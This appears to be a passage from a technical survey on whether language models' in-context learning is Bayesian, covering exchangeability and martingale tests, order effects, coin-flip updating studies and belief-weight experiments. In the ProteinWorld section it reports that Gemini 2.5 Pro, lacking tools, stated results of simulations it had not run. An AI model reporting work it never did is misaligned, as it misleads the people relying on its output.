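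Fan compared training methods on Qwen3, a family of open language models. Two reinforcement learning methods with the same reward signal, PPO and GRPO, produced almost identical updates when the training samples came from close to the reference model (a cosine similarity of 1.000), and quite different ones otherwise (0.107 to 0.358). Reward-weighted fine-tuning has the same target in Fan's theory, but its updates had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2 with those of GRPO, even under good conditions. Fan argues that the equivalence concerns the targets and the form of the updates, not their direction. This preserves the theory but narrows its claim. On a test of 256 mathematics problems, a reward-weighted method solved 106, ordinary fine-tuning 100 and GRPO 97, but these differences are too small to be statistically meaningful.

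Some reasoning models, which are trained heavily with reinforcement learning, do no better or even worse when the prompt contains examples. Fan attributes this to training on prompts without examples, and proposes rewarding the model for its answers to prompts that contain them. The prediction that this would make examples useful again also follows from the simpler idea that models do best on prompts like those in training. The Qwen3 experiments did not test this prediction.

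## Exchangeability and the martingale test

Nobody knows the task prior of a large language model, but some properties hold for Bayesian predictions under every prior, as long as each task generates its examples independently. If a model's predictions lack one of these properties, no prior over such tasks can account for them. Researchers have tested two of these properties, exchangeability and the martingale property.

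### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

A sequence is exchangeable if reordering its items does not change its joint probability. For a coin drawn from the bag of fair and 80%-heads coins, each order of two heads and a tail has probability 0.5 × 0.5³ + 0.5 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 0.127. The flips are not independent, since one head raises the probability of another from 0.65 to 0.68. Words in a sentence are not exchangeable. Ye and Namkoong (2024) point out in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* that the assumption is reasonable only for larger units, such as the question–answer pairs in a prompt.

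If every task generates its examples independently, any mixture of tasks is exchangeable, because the likelihood under each task is a product and the order of the factors makes no difference. De Finetti's theorem, named after the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, is the converse. If an infinite sequence is exchangeable, there is a latent variable $\theta$ with a prior such that, for every length $n$,

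$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int \prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid\theta)\;p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

For coin flips, $\theta$ is the long-run proportion of heads. An exchangeable predictor makes the same predictions as Bayesian inference over $\theta$, even if nobody gave it a prior.

Suppose someone uses Laplace's rule without knowing where it comes from. It gives the sequence head, head, tail a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, and head, tail, head a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2. Both are 1/12. The same agreement holds for longer sequences, so the theorem guarantees that a prior exists, and here it is the uniform one. Now change the rule by squaring the two counts:

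$$p(\text{next flip is heads})=\frac{(\text{heads}+1)^2}{(\text{heads}+1)^2+(\text{tails}+1)^2}$$

This gives the two sequences probabilities of 0.04 and 0.05, so no prior over coins can produce the squared rule, even though each of its predictions depends only on the number of heads and tails so far, not their order.

The theorem applies only to exchangeable sequences that could continue indefinitely. If someone draws both balls from an urn holding one red and one blue, the two orders are equally likely, so the pair is exchangeable. But a mixture of independent, identically distributed draws would give two balls of the same colour at least half the time, which is impossible here. Language models read finite prompts, and Ye and Namkoong acknowledge that their theory leaves out the resulting error.

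### The martingale property

A predictor has the martingale property if, given the data so far, its predicted distribution is the same for the next item and for every later item:

$$p(x_{n+k}=x\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)=p(x_{n+1}=x\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\quad\text{for every }k\ge 1$$

Every exchangeable predictor has this property, because swapping the next item with a later one leaves the joint probability unchanged. With a uniform prior and 7 heads in 10 flips, the chance of heads on the next flip is 8/12. To predict the flip after that, imagine the eleventh flip. It lands heads with probability 8/12, which would raise the prediction to 9/13, and tails with probability 4/12, which would lower it to 8/13:

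$$\frac{8}{12}\times\frac{9}{13}+\frac{4}{12}\times\frac{8}{13}=\frac{104}{156}=\frac{8}{12}$$

An imagined flip contains no information about the coin, so on average it should not change the prediction. The squared rule fails this check. After 7 heads in 10 flips, it predicts heads with probability 0.80, but its average prediction after one imagined flip is 0.81. Its prediction would drift further towards heads as it generated more flips.

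Some predictors have the martingale property without being exchangeable. For example, a predictor of coin flips might start with a 0.5 probability of heads and, after each flip, move a fifth of the way towards 1 for a head or towards 0 for a tail. If the next flip is drawn from the predictor's own probability, that probability stays the same on average. But a head followed by a tail leads to 0.48, while a tail followed by a head leads to 0.52. A predictor that ignores the data and always predicts 0.5 also has the property. So a violation rules out Bayesian inference over independent examples, but having the property does not establish it.

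The property also makes it possible to measure epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty about the latent variable that more data would reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that would remain if the latent variable were known. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the uniform-prior predictor gives heads a probability of 2/3, as would someone who knew that the coin lands heads exactly two thirds of the time. But for heads on both of the next two flips, the person who knew the coin's bias would give a probability of 4/9, or 0.444, while the uniform-prior predictor gives 8/12 × 9/13, or 0.462. The difference, 0.017, is the posterior variance of the coin's bias, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.13.

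In *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025) criticize the common practice of using only one-step predictions, which cannot separate uncertainty about the latent task from randomness within the task. Sampling many long continuations makes it possible to separate them. If the predictor has the martingale property, its predictions along each continuation converge to a limit, which varies between continuations. Statisticians call the distribution of these limits the martingale posterior. For an exchangeable predictor, this is the ordinary Bayesian posterior, so a researcher could recover a model's posterior without looking inside the model.

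### The test on language models

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied these ideas to Llama 2 and Mistral, two open models with 7 billion weights each, and to OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each prompt described the kind of data, stated that the observations were independent draws from one distribution, and listed between 20 and 100 of them. The model then generated further observations one at a time, usually in 200 separate continuations. There were three kinds of data:

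- Coin flips, with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads.
- Numbers from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1.
- Patient records for an invented disease, which affects 70% of patients with a fever and 30% of those without.

Write $z_i^{(j)}$ for the $i$-th generated item in continuation $j$, with $J$ continuations of $m$ items each. The first statistic looks for drift by comparing the first half of each continuation with the second:

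$$T_1=\frac{2}{Jm}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}\left[g\big(z_i^{(j)}\big)-g\big(z_{i+m/2}^{(j)}\big)\right]$$

Here $g$ is either the value itself or its square. The second statistic compares how strongly an item is related to the next item and to one $k$ places later:

$$T_2=\frac{1}{Jm}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{m-k-1}\left(z_{i+1}^{(j)}-z_{i+k}^{(j)}\right)z_i^{(j)}$$

Under the martingale property, both statistics should be zero apart from chance. A model that tends to repeat its last flip would have a positive $T_2$. The third statistic, $T_3$, concerns epistemic uncertainty. The researchers estimated the coin's bias from each continuation and measured the range of the middle half of the estimates. For a Bayesian predictor, this range should shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of observed flips, so quadrupling $n$ should halve it.

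To see how much variation to expect by chance, Falck and colleagues calculated the same statistics for simulated continuations from a Bayesian predictor with a vague prior. A model failed a check if its statistic fell outside the simulated 95% interval. The choice of prior made little difference. In one coin setting, starting with eleven imaginary tails instead of one changed the interval by only about 0.0001.

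| Data | Length of continuation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | Half the observed data | Most models passed; GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins |
| Coin flips | Twice the observed data | Failures were more frequent |
| Coin flips | Ten times the observed data | Llama 2 and Mistral drifted steadily towards heads |
| Gaussian, mean −1 | Half the observed data | All models tested failed except GPT-3.5 |
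| Patient records | Half the observed data | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models tested, both failed |

The short coin-flip test is also the least sensitive. With 50 observed flips of a fair coin and 200 continuations, chance can move $T_1$ by about 2.8 percentage points in either direction when each continuation has 25 flips, but by only 1.4 points when it has 100. A model with a small, steady drift could therefore pass the short test and fail the long one.

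The failures on long continuations are less damaging than they look, because small errors accumulate. If a model had a 1% chance of going off course at each flip, it would do so in 22% of 25-flip continuations and 63% of 100-flip ones. Falck and colleagues therefore rely mainly on short continuations and discard outlying ones before calculating the statistics.

GPT-3.5 passed the Gaussian checks, but the numbers it generated had a variance of only 0.71. A Bayesian predictor given a true variance of 1 must predict a variance above 1, because its uncertainty about the mean adds to the noise. The prompt stated the true variance, but GPT-3.5 failed to use it.

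On $T_3$, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian predictor's. Mistral and the largest GPT-3 model came closer to the right rate. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had few observations. Falck and colleagues argue that no single prior would explain both of GPT-3.5's errors. A prior concentrated near the true value could make the model overconfident at first, but its uncertainty would then stay low, whereas GPT-3.5's was too high once it had many observations.

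GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models in the study trained further to follow instructions, did worst overall. Because the Bayesian account concerns pretraining, their failures are weaker evidence against it than those of Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3. The researchers also fine-tuned the smallest GPT-3 model on 10,000 sequences of coin flips, each from a coin with a randomly chosen bias. The fine-tuned model came closer to satisfying the martingale property but still failed some of the checks.

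### What a violation refutes

Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. This follows only if a Bayesian predictor would treat the examples as independent draws. An exact Bayesian predictor whose prior allows order to matter can fail the martingale test.

Suppose half of all sequences come from a fair coin. The other half come from a sticky source, whose first flip is fair and which then repeats the previous result 90% of the time. This is a small mixture of Markov chains, processes in which the next item depends only on the current one. After three heads, Bayes' theorem gives the sticky source a probability of 0.76. The exact predictions are then

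| Flip | Probability of heads |
|---|---|
| Next | 0.81 |
| Second from now | 0.74 |
| Third from now | 0.70 |
| Far in the future | 0.50 |

These predictions drift, yet they are the best possible for this mixture. The Bayesian predictor studied by Xie and colleagues is not exchangeable either, because their documents come from hidden Markov models. Falck and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, but argue that the other assumptions in Xie and colleagues' proof make the likelihood approximately a product over examples, so the predictor should behave much like one that treats the examples as independent.

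A better reply is that a Bayesian predictor of this kind learns from the data whether order matters. After 50 flips of a fair coin, the odds against the sticky source are typically tens of billions to one, so the drift nearly disappears. This prior therefore can't explain why Llama 2 and Mistral drifted towards heads after 100 observed flips, in prompts that said the flips were independent.

Other priors could explain this result. If some documents begin with random digits and then degenerate into repetition, a predictor trained on them would expect a run of flips to do the same, and no number of ordinary flips at the start could rule out a later shift to repetition. Since all text can be treated as the product of a single task, the test cannot refute the claim that a model's predictions are Bayesian under some prior.

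The results refute the narrower claim that these models treat examples as independent draws from one latent task and update on them exactly. Many theoretical analyses make this assumption about the examples, and inferring a model's epistemic uncertainty from its continuations depends on it. The results are also evidence about the prior. A model pretrained on ordinary text, where order nearly always matters, apparently does not switch to treating items as independent just because they are described that way in the prompt.

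### Are models Bayesian on average over orderings?

*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) traces violations of exchangeability to positional encodings, which mark each token's position in the text. Without these encodings, a single attention layer gives the same weighted average whatever the order of the earlier tokens. The paper argues that we should judge a model by its average performance over all orderings of the examples.

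Let $b$ be the Bayesian prediction, $q_g$ the model's prediction for ordering $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of the model's predictions over orderings. The model's average excess loss then splits into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q_g)=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim b}\big[\ln\bar q(y)-\mathbb{E}_g\ln q_g(y)\big]}_{\text{cost of depending on order}}$$

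Suppose the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.67, and the model predicts 0.60 for one ordering and 0.74 for the other. The average prediction is correct, so the excess loss of only about 0.011 nats comes entirely from the dependence on order. A model can therefore have a nearly optimal loss and still fail a test of exchangeability.

To isolate the effect of positional encodings, Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers on coin flips with four kinds of encoding and with none. When they shuffled the flips in a prompt, the variance of the prediction was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶ with an encoding and about 10⁻¹⁶ without one, which is zero up to rounding error. The zero was guaranteed because they had designed the network to ignore order when it had no encoding.

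The other variances are more informative because they are so small. Even a variance of 10⁻⁶ is a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. The researchers ran a similar test on an OpenAI model through its public interface and found a standard deviation of about 10 points after 20 flips and 5 points after 200. Positional encodings let a network depend on order, but networks trained only on independent flips learned to ignore them almost completely. The much larger effect in the OpenAI model more likely comes from its training on text where order matters.

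Their experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, supports the same conclusion. They kept the weights fixed but restarted the position count at every demonstration, so the network no longer received each demonstration's place in the list. In a prediction task where order was irrelevant, this cut the variance due to order by a factor of 21 and raised the loss only slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636. But the model uses position because it is often useful, and in a task where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.124 to 0.660.

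Qwen2.5-7B's predictions on coin flips, averaged over orderings, were close to those of a Bayesian predictor. The divergence was 0.011 bits after 4 flips and 0.002 bits after 256. After 4 flips, the predictions were also much closer to the Bayesian predictor than to the observed frequency of heads. But the comparison counts only the probability that the model gave to the two valid symbols, which was about 91% of the total after 4 flips. Counting the rest would add roughly 0.14 bits to the loss after 4 flips, over ten times the reported divergence, but a negligible amount after 256.

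Order dependence also raised log loss only slightly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Averaging Qwen2.5-7B's predictions over 16 orderings of eight demonstrations reduced its log loss from 0.7235 to 0.7212, with no reliable change in accuracy. On multiple-choice questions made from GSM8K, averaging over eight orderings reduced the loss from 1.54 to 1.49.

One of the paper's measurements does not bear on exchangeability. It compares the probability of a flip given all the earlier flips with its probability when the most recent earlier flip is left out. For the OpenAI model, the average gap between the two log probabilities fell from 0.74 at 10 flips to 0.26 at 50. An exact Bayesian predictor also has a gap, because every new flip should change its prediction. With a uniform prior, I estimate that its average gap for the same sequences would be 0.11 at 10 flips and 0.02 at 50. The model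 therefore responds too strongly to the latest flip, but part of its gap is ordinary learning.

Averaging over orderings also does not address everything that Falck and colleagues found. The squared rule depends only on the counts of heads and tails, so averaging over orderings leaves its predictions unchanged, and they still drift. Falck and colleagues shuffled the observed data afresh for every continuation when they calculated $T_1$ and $T_2$, so the violations they found are already averages over orderings.

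In the abstract of their paper's first version, Chlon and colleagues credited transformers with "optimal information-theoretic performance". Their claims are now more modest. They say that a transformer that violates exchangeability cannot be exactly equivalent to a Bayesian posterior but can still have a log loss close to the Bayesian one, and that their results do not show that transformers contain literal posteriors. This position is much easier to defend, though "Bayesian in expectation" then means little more than "accurate on average".

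### Training models to have the property

Ye and Namkoong tried three ways to make a transformer exchangeable. They shuffled the examples during training, added a penalty for any difference between its one-step and two-step predictions, and designed a network without positional encodings in which each example is a single token. The redesigned network worked best. It had 0.2 million weights, and on linear regression it handled prompts longer than those in training far better than a standard transformer with 9 million.

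The design did not make up for short training sequences. For regression with eight inputs, the divergence between the network's posterior and the exact one was 6.2 after training on sequences of 8 examples and 0.19 after training on sequences of 128. Mittal, Namkoong and colleagues later proved that several transformer designs proposed for exchangeable data do not guarantee exchangeability. In their synthetic tests, such designs could do significantly worse than a standard transformer. As the squared rule illustrates, ignoring the order of past items is not enough to make the whole sequence exchangeable.

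In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-3 7B, on multiple-choice questions. They instructed the model to answer the same question repeatedly in one text and recorded the probability of each option at every step. In their main example, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. A stable average is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it. The prompts contained no worked examples, so this experiment tests whether a model's answers are consistent with one another and provides little evidence about how it learns from demonstrations.

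They reduced the drift in two ways. One was to put a few "seed" answers in the prompt, which the model had produced independently beforehand. The other was to fine-tune the model so that its early predictions matched its later ones. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy:

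| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Ask once | 78% | 0.107 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50% | 0.127 |
| Repeated answers, one seed | 74% | 0.152 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78% | 0.197 |
| Fine-tuned, one seed | 78% | 0.114 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 77% | 0.067 |

Without seeds, the probabilities settled on much worse answers than the model gives when asked once. Adding seeds reduced the drift and restored accuracy but worsened calibration on this test. Fine-tuning with five seeds gave the best calibration here, though not on every test. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the martingale property as necessary for valid Bayesian inference but not sufficient for good calibration. The property constrains how predictions change as a model generates its own data, so a model can satisfy it even if its predictions are wrong from the start.

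## Whether language models update beliefs as Bayes' rule requires

A failed martingale test is evidence against a large class of Bayesian explanations, but it does not show where an update went wrong. To find the error, researchers need a prior and a likelihood so they can calculate the correct posterior. Some specify both in the task, and others measure both from the model. In these studies, a "belief" is the probability a model assigns to a hypothesis, whatever process produces it.

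### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of hypothesis $A$ against hypothesis $B$ are the ratio of their probabilities. Dividing Bayes' theorem for $A$ by Bayes' theorem for $B$ cancels the denominator:

$$\underbrace{\frac{p(A\mid x)}{p(B\mid x)}}_{\text{posterior odds}}=\underbrace{\frac{p(x\mid A)}{p(x\mid B)}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}}\times\underbrace{\frac{p(A)}{p(B)}}_{\text{prior odds}}$$

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, so a given piece of evidence shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the prior was.

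Suppose a stranger's favourite author is either Jane Austen or Charles Dickens, with prior probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The stranger then mentions liking subtle irony, which an admirer of Austen is six times as likely to do as an admirer of Dickens. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/4 by 6 gives posterior odds of 6/4 for Austen, which is a probability of 0.6. In natural logarithms, the prior log odds of −1.4 plus the log likelihood ratio of 1.8 give posterior log odds of 0.4.

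A study can look for this update in next-token probabilities, in a probability the model states, or in a decision. To test next-token probabilities, researchers give the model the remark followed by "My favourite author is" and check whether the probabilities of the two names are in the ratio 3 to 2. If they ask the model how likely Austen is, it should state 60%. If they ask which author's novel to give the stranger, and either wrong choice would be equally bad, it should choose Austen. The model should make the same choice whenever its probability for Austen is above 50%, so decisions give the least information about the size of an update.

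| Source of failure | What the model does | Its probability for Austen | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor prior | Uses prior odds of 1/4 when the true odds are even | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Misjudged likelihood | Treats the remark as only twice as likely from an admirer of Austen | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Wrong combination | Shifts its log odds by 46% of what its own likelihood ratio implies | 0.36 | 0.60 |

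A model that misjudged the likelihood ratio as 2.3 but combined it correctly with the prior would also answer 0.36. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the final answer alone whether the model misjudged the likelihood or combined it wrongly with the prior, so they have to measure the prior and likelihood or hold them fixed.

### Biased coins

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, measured next-token probabilities in small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2. Before showing the models any flips, they prompted each one with 50 wordings such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and every model favoured heads. They then added a statement of the form "When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time." Models without instruction tuning still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, whatever the percentage.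 Instruction-tuned versions followed the stated percentage slightly better, mostly when it was 0% or 100%.

Actual flips in the prompt affected the predictions more than a statement of the coin's exact rate did. Three flips clearly improved the predictions, although even 100 did not make them fully match the coin's rate. A Bayesian who trusted the statement would learn more from it than from three flips.

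To examine the updates themselves, Gupta and colleagues used sequences of 100 flips in which the chance of heads fell from 75% to 25% halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian updating gives every flip equal weight. The researchers fitted a variant that multiplies the old counts of heads, $\alpha$, and tails, $\beta$, by a discount factor $\gamma$ before adding each new flip:

$$\alpha\leftarrow\gamma\alpha+[\text{heads}],\qquad \beta\leftarrow\gamma\beta+[\text{tails}],\qquad p(\text{heads})=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

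With $\gamma$ below 1, the total count levels off at $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the number of flips the predictor effectively remembers:

| Model | Fitted discount factor | Flips remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 11.2 |

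The table shows that the models update in the right direction but often by the wrong amount. Gupta and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that the models broadly follow Bayes' rule with a slight discount and that most of the error comes from poor priors. A Bayesian who suspected that the coin might change would also discount old flips, but would not ignore all but the last one or two after seeing 50. Discounting also shrinks the prior's contribution, so an initial preference for heads cannot explain errors late in the sequence.

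*Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) reports the same forgetting with a six-sided die whose favoured face changed and a Gaussian whose mean jumped from 2 to −2. The fitted discount factor was below 1 for every model. The models' distance from the best-fitting discounted predictor was typically under 13% of the total error, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the error to a misspecified model rather than faulty updating. But they chose the discount factor to match each model's predictions, which makes a close match easier. The rest of the error is that predictor's distance from the true distribution, which arises partly because any learner needs time to notice a change.

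Larger models are not always closer to the Bayesian answer. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) gave seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion weights 100 coin flips, one per turn of a conversation, and compared their predictions with those of Bayes' rule under a uniform prior. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones frequently moved too far towards 0% or 100%. In a task with film ratings, larger models were better at inferring which of four types a user belonged to, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of how the user would rate one particular film not in the sequence. Some of that gap was unavoidable, because the Bayesian reference had full rating distributions while the models had only averages.

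### The Bayesian coherence coefficient

A comparison with a uniform prior penalises a model for having any other prior. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, avoid this by taking the prior and the likelihood from the model. Their dataset has ten categories, such as novelists, each with at least five options, 20 pieces of evidence and three opening remarks. For two novelists and a piece of evidence, they measure

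- the prior odds, from the probabilities of the two names before the evidence;
- the likelihood ratio, from the probabilities of the evidence after each name;
- the posterior odds, from the probabilities of the two names after the evidence.

Bayes' rule requires a model's log odds to change by the log likelihood ratio. The Bayesian coherence coefficient is the correlation between the actual and required changes over 6,460 comparisons. The slope of the line through the same points measures the size of the model's updates relative to the required ones, and it would be 1 for exact Bayesian updating.

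| Family | Weights (billions) | Coefficient | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.6 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.35 → 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.0 | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.34 → 0.40 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 → 10.3 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 → 8.0 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.38 → 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 → 14.8 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.39 → 0.48 |

Across all the models, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of weights. It also rose with scores on four of six standard benchmarks. It rose only slightly with more training steps, and that trend was not statistically significant.

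Imran and colleagues chose a correlation because a measure of error can give a perfect score to a model that has learned nothing. A model that gave every token the same probability would always have a likelihood ratio of 1 and an update of zero, and so no error. But a correlation ignores scale, so a model whose updates were always a tenth of the correct size could have a coefficient of 1. The slopes show that the real models updated much too little. With Llama's slope of 0.46, evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by about 2.9.

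Part of this shortfall may come from the measurement. Random error in the measured likelihoods flattens the fitted slope even if the true relation is exact. The likelihood is also measured on text where the name comes before the evidence, and the posterior on text where it comes after. People don't order their sentences at random, so a perfect predictor of ordinary text need not satisfy the equation exactly.

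### Forecasts, animals and invented proteins

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models to state probabilities and first checked whether these were coherent. A person who assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two exclusive outcomes, one of which must happen, should be willing to pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that pays exactly 1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and one exists only if the probabilities break a basic axiom of probability.

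The researchers built 30 scenarios from ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events. Ten tested whether the probabilities of exhaustive outcomes added up to one, ten whether a broader event was at least as probable as a narrower one, and ten whether two descriptions of the same event got the same probability. When they asked each question in a separate chat, more than half of the judgments were open to a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A model that can see its earlier answers can make the next one fit them, so consistency within a chat does not imply that the model has a stable belief.

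Two further tasks measured updating over a series of experiments. In a version of Twenty Questions, models narrowed down 40 target animals. The reference posterior started from a uniform prior over the model's own list of candidates and used the model's own judgments of how likely each answer was for each animal. In ProteinWorld, an invented setting, the model had to work out which of eight fictional protein classes had produced up to six results. The prompt contained the prior and every distribution needed for the calculation. The researchers scored each answer by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference, which heavily penalises ruling out a plausible hypothesis. For example, giving a probability of one in a million to a hypothesis with a reference probability of 0.1 adds about 1.15 nats to the divergence.

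Without written reasoning, all five open models diverged from the reference after only a few experiments. By the end, the probability they gave to the right answer was on average over 30 percentage points lower than the probability given by a Bayesian agent choosing its own experiments. The newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability.

With reasoning switched on, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior in the simple version of ProteinWorld, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic. In Twenty Questions, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified that a harder version of ProteinWorld had no closed-form solution, but without tools it reported the output of simulations it had not run. When it could execute Python, it wrote a working simulation and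 matched the reference.

In these successes, the models wrote out Bayes' theorem and calculated with it, so the results do not support the idea that a network performs Bayesian inference implicitly as it predicts the next token.

### The evidence behind an answer

Two beliefs can give the same prediction but require different updates. With a uniform prior, one head in two flips and 20 heads in 40 both give a probability of 0.5 that the next flip is heads. Another head raises the first probability to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, distinguish a belief's content, which is its current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations it is worth.

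To measure weight, they give a model old evidence with a proportion $\pi$ of heads, add $m$ new flips with a proportion $\kappa$ of heads, and fit

$$p_{\text{after}}=c+a\,\pi+S\,\kappa,\qquad w=m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

The slope $a$ measures how much the old evidence counts, and $S$ how much the new flips count. For a Bayesian with a uniform prior, 64 old flips and 16 new ones, $a$ is 64/82 and $S$ is 16/82, so the weight $w$, the number of flips the old evidence is worth, is 64. For a model with $a = 0.5$ and $S = 0.4$, the old evidence would count as only 20 flips.

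Li and colleagues tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion weights. They presented the same 64 flips either as a full record or as a summary of the counts, which is equivalent for a Bayesian. They also asked for the estimate in two ways, as the expected number of heads in the next 100 flips or as the chance of heads on the next one. The table gives the weights for five of the larger models:

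| Model | Expected heads in 100: record | Expected heads in 100: summary | Next flip: record | Next flip: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 8.7 | 27 | 25 |

Bayes' rule requires every weight to be 64. Doubt about a summary's accuracy could justify a weight below 64, but hardly one of 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. Layout also mattered. In the three models where the researchers could test this, next-token predictions hardly responded to the 16 new flips when those flips continued the line of the old record instead of starting a new one.

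Next-token probabilities and stated estimates also drew on different parts of the prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, the next-token probability of heads followed a record of 64 flips (slope 0.74) but hardly followed a rate stated in the prompt (slope 0.01). The model's stated estimate followed rates and counts stated in the prompt but hardly followed the record (slope 0.02). This helps explain why Gupta and colleagues, who measured only next-token probabilities, found that models ignored statements about a coin's bias.

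Li and colleagues propose that models don't store how much evidence supports an answer, but recompute it from the text each time. Two further experiments are consistent with this. In one, the researchers directly altered the activations of two 8-billion-parameter models, which changed the prediction without adding any evidence to the prompt. Sixteen new flips removed most of the change, but an unrelated passage of the same length did not. In the other, a similar change to a third model that relies less on attention lasted about as well as a belief based on real flips.

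In the other experiment, three models reasoned before they answered. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, even when they had miscounted. With this reasoning, they gave both the record and the summary a weight of 58 to 67 flips. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight of about 64 flips, though the researchers could not switch off Opus 5.5's reasoning step. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a record.

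### From beliefs to decisions

To make a decision, a model must update its beliefs and then turn them into a choice, so researchers who see only a bad decision cannot tell whether the error lies in the belief or the choice. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) compares models' stated beliefs with their decisions in clinical diagnosis. It finds that the statements are imperfect summaries of the beliefs implied by the decisions, with smaller gaps for the strongest models.

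Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) use a flight-booking task in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The user's choice depends on hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that an exact Bayesian program, which updates its beliefs about these preferences and recommends the flight with the highest expected value, picks the user's choice 81% of the time. Off-the-shelf language models did considerably worse.

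The researchers compared the original Gemma 2 9B with two fine-tuned versions, one trained on the Bayesian program's recommendations and the other on users' real choices. The version trained on recommendations matched the program's recommendations in 84% of cases, compared with 69% for the version trained on real choices. The original model was close to the chance level of 33%. In principle, unlimited training on real choices should also lead to Bayesian probabilities, since those choices follow the posterior predictive distribution. With limited training, the program's recommendations are probably a less noisy training signal, because they depend only on information that the model also has.

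To look at the beliefs, Tsvilodub and colleagues trained linear probes to read the preference probabilities from the networks' activations. They passed these decoded beliefs to the Bayesian program, which made the recommendation in the model's place:

| Fine-tuned on | Agreement with the Bayesian program | Agreement when the program uses the model's decoded beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| The program's recommendations | 0.84 | 0.86 |
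| Users' real choices | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The model that learned from the program's recommendations chose almost as well as its decoded beliefs allowed, so most of its remaining error came from those beliefs. The other model had worse beliefs and used them less well. When the researchers inserted activations representing a particular preference, the first model's recommendations changed as Bayes' rule required with a balanced accuracy of 0.77, while the second model's balanced accuracy was 0.52, near chance. Inserting the first model's beliefs into the second raised the second's accuracy only to 0.61.

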